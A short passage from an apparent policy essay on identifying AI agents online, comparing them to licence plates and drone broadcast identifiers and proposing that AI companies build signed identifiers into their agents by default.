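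Investigators did better in Los Angeles in January 2025, when a drone hit a firefighting aircraft. The FBI recovered pieces of the drone and within weeks identified its pilot, who had lost sight of it while trying to look at the fire damage. An AI agent leaves no physical debris, only logs, which may be on computers controlled by someone who wants to delete them.

The licence-plate comparison fails most clearly for agents that have no identifier. A police officer can see that a car has no plate, and a guard with a receiver can tell that a drone overhead is not broadcasting an identifier, but an agent without one looks like a customer using Chrome. Unless businesses get much better at detecting agents, they will again have to ask every customer for proof of being human.

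The drone example still suggests putting the duty on manufacturers. AI companies could build signed identifiers into their agents by default, as drone makers build in transmitters, so users would not have to do anything. This would cover most agents at little cost, but it would help mainly with accidents and negligence, and much less with people who take care not to be found.
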